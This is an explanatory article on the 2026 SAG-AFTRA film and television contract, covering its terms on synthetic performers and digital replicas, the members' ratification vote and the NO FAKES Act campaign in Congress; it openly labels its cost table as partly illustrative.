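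### The 2026 talks

Talks on the TV/theatrical contract opened on February 9, 2026, about four months earlier than usual. In the America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, Crabtree-Ireland said he and Astin wanted time to work through hard issues before the old contract was close to expiring. The negotiating committee, which Astin chaired, went through thousands of proposals from members to decide what to ask for. In SAG-AFTRA's *A Letter From the President* (2026), written during the talks, Astin reported "a marked improvement" in communication with the studios and said both sides had agreed not to discuss the bargaining in the media.

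The two sides paused talks on March 15 so that the studios could negotiate with the screenwriters. They resumed on April 27 and reached a tentative deal on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The deal came eight weeks before the old contract expired, and there was no strike.

The union's best-known AI proposal was the "Tilly tax," a fee on synthetic performers meant to make them cost as much as human actors. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported that during the pause, Crabtree-Ireland told a labor summit in Washington that the union had to "make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans." According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the union was expected to propose that a production pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the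 role.

One of the new forms of hiring in the 2026 contract sets a minimum of $12,889 for a guest role in one episode of a half-hour comedy, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's summary of the deal. The other figures in this table are invented for illustration. They assume benefit contributions add 25% to the actor's pay, travel and wardrobe cost $3,000, and generating the synthetic performer costs $2,000.

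| Cost | Human actor | Synthetic performer, no fee | Synthetic performer, with fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, or a fee equal to it | $12,889 | $0 | $12,889 |
| Benefit contributions, or a fee equal to them | $3,222 | $0 | $3,222 |
| Travel and wardrobe | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Generating the performer | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $19,111 | $2,000 | $18,111 |

The fee cuts the studio's saving on a synthetic performer from $17,111 to $1,000. Some saving remains because the fee matches the human actor's pay and benefits but not the other costs of bringing a person to the set. The actor would also earn residuals later, so the fee would have to include those to keep the costs close.

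The union already had a fee like this in advertising. Under its 2025 commercials contract, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal on camera pays one and a half times the session fee, the basic payment for a performer's work on a commercial, plus benefit contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). The union negotiated those terms while Drescher was president.

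The film and television studios refused to pay such a fee. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and the studios dislike setting terms for technology before they have used it. If they had no plans to use synthetic performers, the fee would have cost them nothing for now, so their refusal suggests that they wanted to keep the option open.

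### What the union got instead of the fee

Under the 2026 contract, a studio that wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role must notify the union and show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The two sides then have about 26 days to bargain. The studio can go ahead without an agreement, but the union can take the studio to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human actor would have been paid.

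Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that replicas of actors and synthetic performers have nearly the same capabilities, so he expected a comparison between them to rule out most uses of synthetic performers. If a studio wanted a synthetic taxi driver because a crash scene was too dangerous for an actor, the union could answer that a replica would be just as safe, and the actor would have to consent and be paid. He said a synthetic performer might be allowed for a character who is artificial in the story.

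This goes well beyond the 2023 contract, which only required notice and bargaining over payment. But the studios agreed that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers without significant additional value, which is weaker than a promise not to. Neither side defined what counts as significant additional value, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A studio might argue that the money it saves on a crowd of minor characters adds value to the film by paying for better effects, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that qualifies.

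Crabtree-Ireland thinks the vagueness helps the union, because a studio that can't predict an arbitrator's decision takes a financial risk. He also expects producers to be put off by having to fit a month of bargaining into their schedules. It might deter a production in a hurry, but a studio that plans a film a year ahead can easily allow for the month. The Tilly tax would have been a more dependable deterrent, because a studio would have owed it every time. Under the new system, a studio that proves its case may owe nothing beyond what it agrees to in bargaining.

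### The other AI terms

The contract has more precise rules on replicas. The 2026 terms in the table come from the Association of Talent Agents.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas built from footage shot for the film, without a scan | Detailed rules for replicas made with the performer's participation | The same protections apply without a scan |
| Altered footage | No consent needed if the result stays substantially "as scripted" | "Scripted" covers only a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene |
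| Replicas made independently of the performer's work on the film | Consent, but no minimum fee | At least a day performer's minimum pay, plus residuals if a human would earn them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the performer had consented before the strike | Banned where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
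| Security | No rules on storage | Limited access and "commercially reasonable" protection |
| Sale or transfer of a replica | No matching rule | The studio stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner, who must accept the same rules |
| Reason for a scan | No matching rule | The studio must have an "articulable business reason" but need not volunteer it |
| Licensing performances for AI training | Regular meetings to discuss payment, "if any" | Notice of each covered license, and a meeting about it if the union asks |

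Studios also may not use a child's replica in nude or simulated sexual scenes. They may use performers' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans only for purposes related to the film or for security.

The rule on scripts closes a loophole that studios could have used. For example, an actor might film a scene in which her character refuses a bribe, and the writers might later decide that the character should accept it. Under the old wording, the studio could have altered her performance and argued that it matched the new script. Now the studio needs the actor's consent, because she had not received that script when she filmed the scene.

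The security rules address part of Slavin's complaint about the 2023 contract, but they do not provide the full list he wanted of companies with access to members' data. Performers also gained the same protection during strikes that video game actors won in 2025. That protection will not help film actors much until 2030, because they cannot strike over the terms of the new four-year contract before then.

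The weakest terms concern AI training. A studio must notify the union when it sells an outside company a license to train a commercial, publicly available generative AI system on performances covered by the contract. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any." Astin and Slavin had both wanted performers to earn money from training, but the contract guarantees them none, and the studio could keep all the money from the license. The notification rule does not cover a studio that trains its own model, or an AI company that copies films without a license.

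### The vote and the critics

The National Board approved the deal with 89% of the vote. Astin called it "a very strong deal that builds on the gains of 2023," in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. He thanked the volunteer committee and the staff negotiators, led by Crabtree-Ireland and Ray Rodriguez, according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026). Crabtree-Ireland gave most of the detailed public explanations of the AI terms, while Astin presented the deal as a whole.

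Members voted from May 14 to June 4 and approved the contract by 91.42% to 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%. About 17.6% of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023, when turnout was twice as high. Opposition had clearly shrunk, but members were also less interested in the vote. As in 2023, they voted on the whole contract, not on the AI terms alone.

Some members warned that the new test would hardly restrain studios that wanted to use AI performers, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Critics also thought the union was wrong to accept a four-year contract instead of the usual three when AI was changing so fast. Longer contracts were the studios' top priority in that year's talks with every union, because they wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. If synthetic performers become common in 2028, the union can bargain and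 go to arbitration, but it cannot strike over them for another two years.

Crabtree-Ireland told members who wanted a ban that the union could not enforce one against AI companies that have no contract with it, and that the studios feared losing out to those companies. This explains why the studios would resist a ban and why it would not protect every job, but a ban could still be useful because it would bind the studios that employ most of the actors under this contract. A better defense of the deal is that no Hollywood union had won much more. Astin said the deal was "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve." RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) described the screenwriters' AI safeguards as notably weaker. Like the actors, the writers got notice of training licenses but no guaranteed payment.

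AI was not the main issue for some members. Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes* reports that Slavin named health care and pensions alongside AI as the key questions in the talks. Slavin's former running mate, Peter Antico, led the opposition to the contract's plan to merge the union's two pension funds, which he called a "recipe for disaster." The handful of board members who opposed the deal also objected to the merger.

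Crabtree-Ireland said merging the two pension plans would give pensions to nearly 1,000 more members a year, people who earn enough across both plans but not enough in either one. The terms on health cover were more mixed. Studios will contribute 1% more, but the earnings members need to qualify will rise by 1% a year, and those who qualify face a one-time premium increase.

On jobs, Astin put a federal tax incentive for filming in the United States ahead of AI. In his spring letter to members, he called it "the single most important action that can be taken to create jobs." It could bring back work that has gone abroad, but it would not stop a studio from filling some of the roles with synthetic performers.

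### The campaign in Congress

The NO FAKES Act would protect people from companies and individuals who have no contract with the union. It would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized digital replica, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). A license would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses. It could last no more than 10 years while the person was alive, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (Free Speech Coalition, 2026).

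The bill would also create a process for removing replicas from online platforms. Crabtree-Ireland has a personal reason to want one. He told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that during the 2023 contract vote, someone posted a deepfake of him making false statements about the deal. Instagram removed it voluntarily, but only after five days, by which time tens of thousands of people had seen it.

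The bill would do little about Tilly Norwood, because it protects real people from being copied. The union has supported separate state laws on synthetic performers in advertising. New York now requires advertisers to disclose them, and Michelle Hurd, the union's secretary-treasurer, testified for a similar bill in California, according to SAG-AFTRA. Disclosure laws like these do not stop advertisers from using synthetic performers.

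Astin's role in this campaign was mainly to speak for it. In the spring of 2026, he went to Washington with Hurd and the union's executive vice president, Linda Powell, to lobby Congress. In his letter to members, he argued for the bill by writing, "We should all own and control our own voices and likenesses." In June, he gave a keynote speech to nearly 1,000 delegates at the AFL-CIO convention. The union backed the AI resolutions there and proposed its own resolution on film tax incentives, which passed unanimously, according to SAG-AFTRA (2026).

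Astin also testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee, in a hearing whose papers are dated June 30. According to the biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives, his testimony to Congress came out of his work on the union's Government and Public Policy Committee and was meant to secure "legislative guardrails around digital replica use." He argued for a bill that the union had already supported under Drescher.

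By then, the bill's sponsors had introduced a revised version in both chambers (May 20), and the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously (June 18), according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

On September 30, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He said it was not ready and might restrict satire and other protected speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Chris Coons, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, replied that it had already been through hearings and committee votes and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."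 Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on it. The Senate could still pass the bill by an ordinary vote, but the sponsors will have to start again if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
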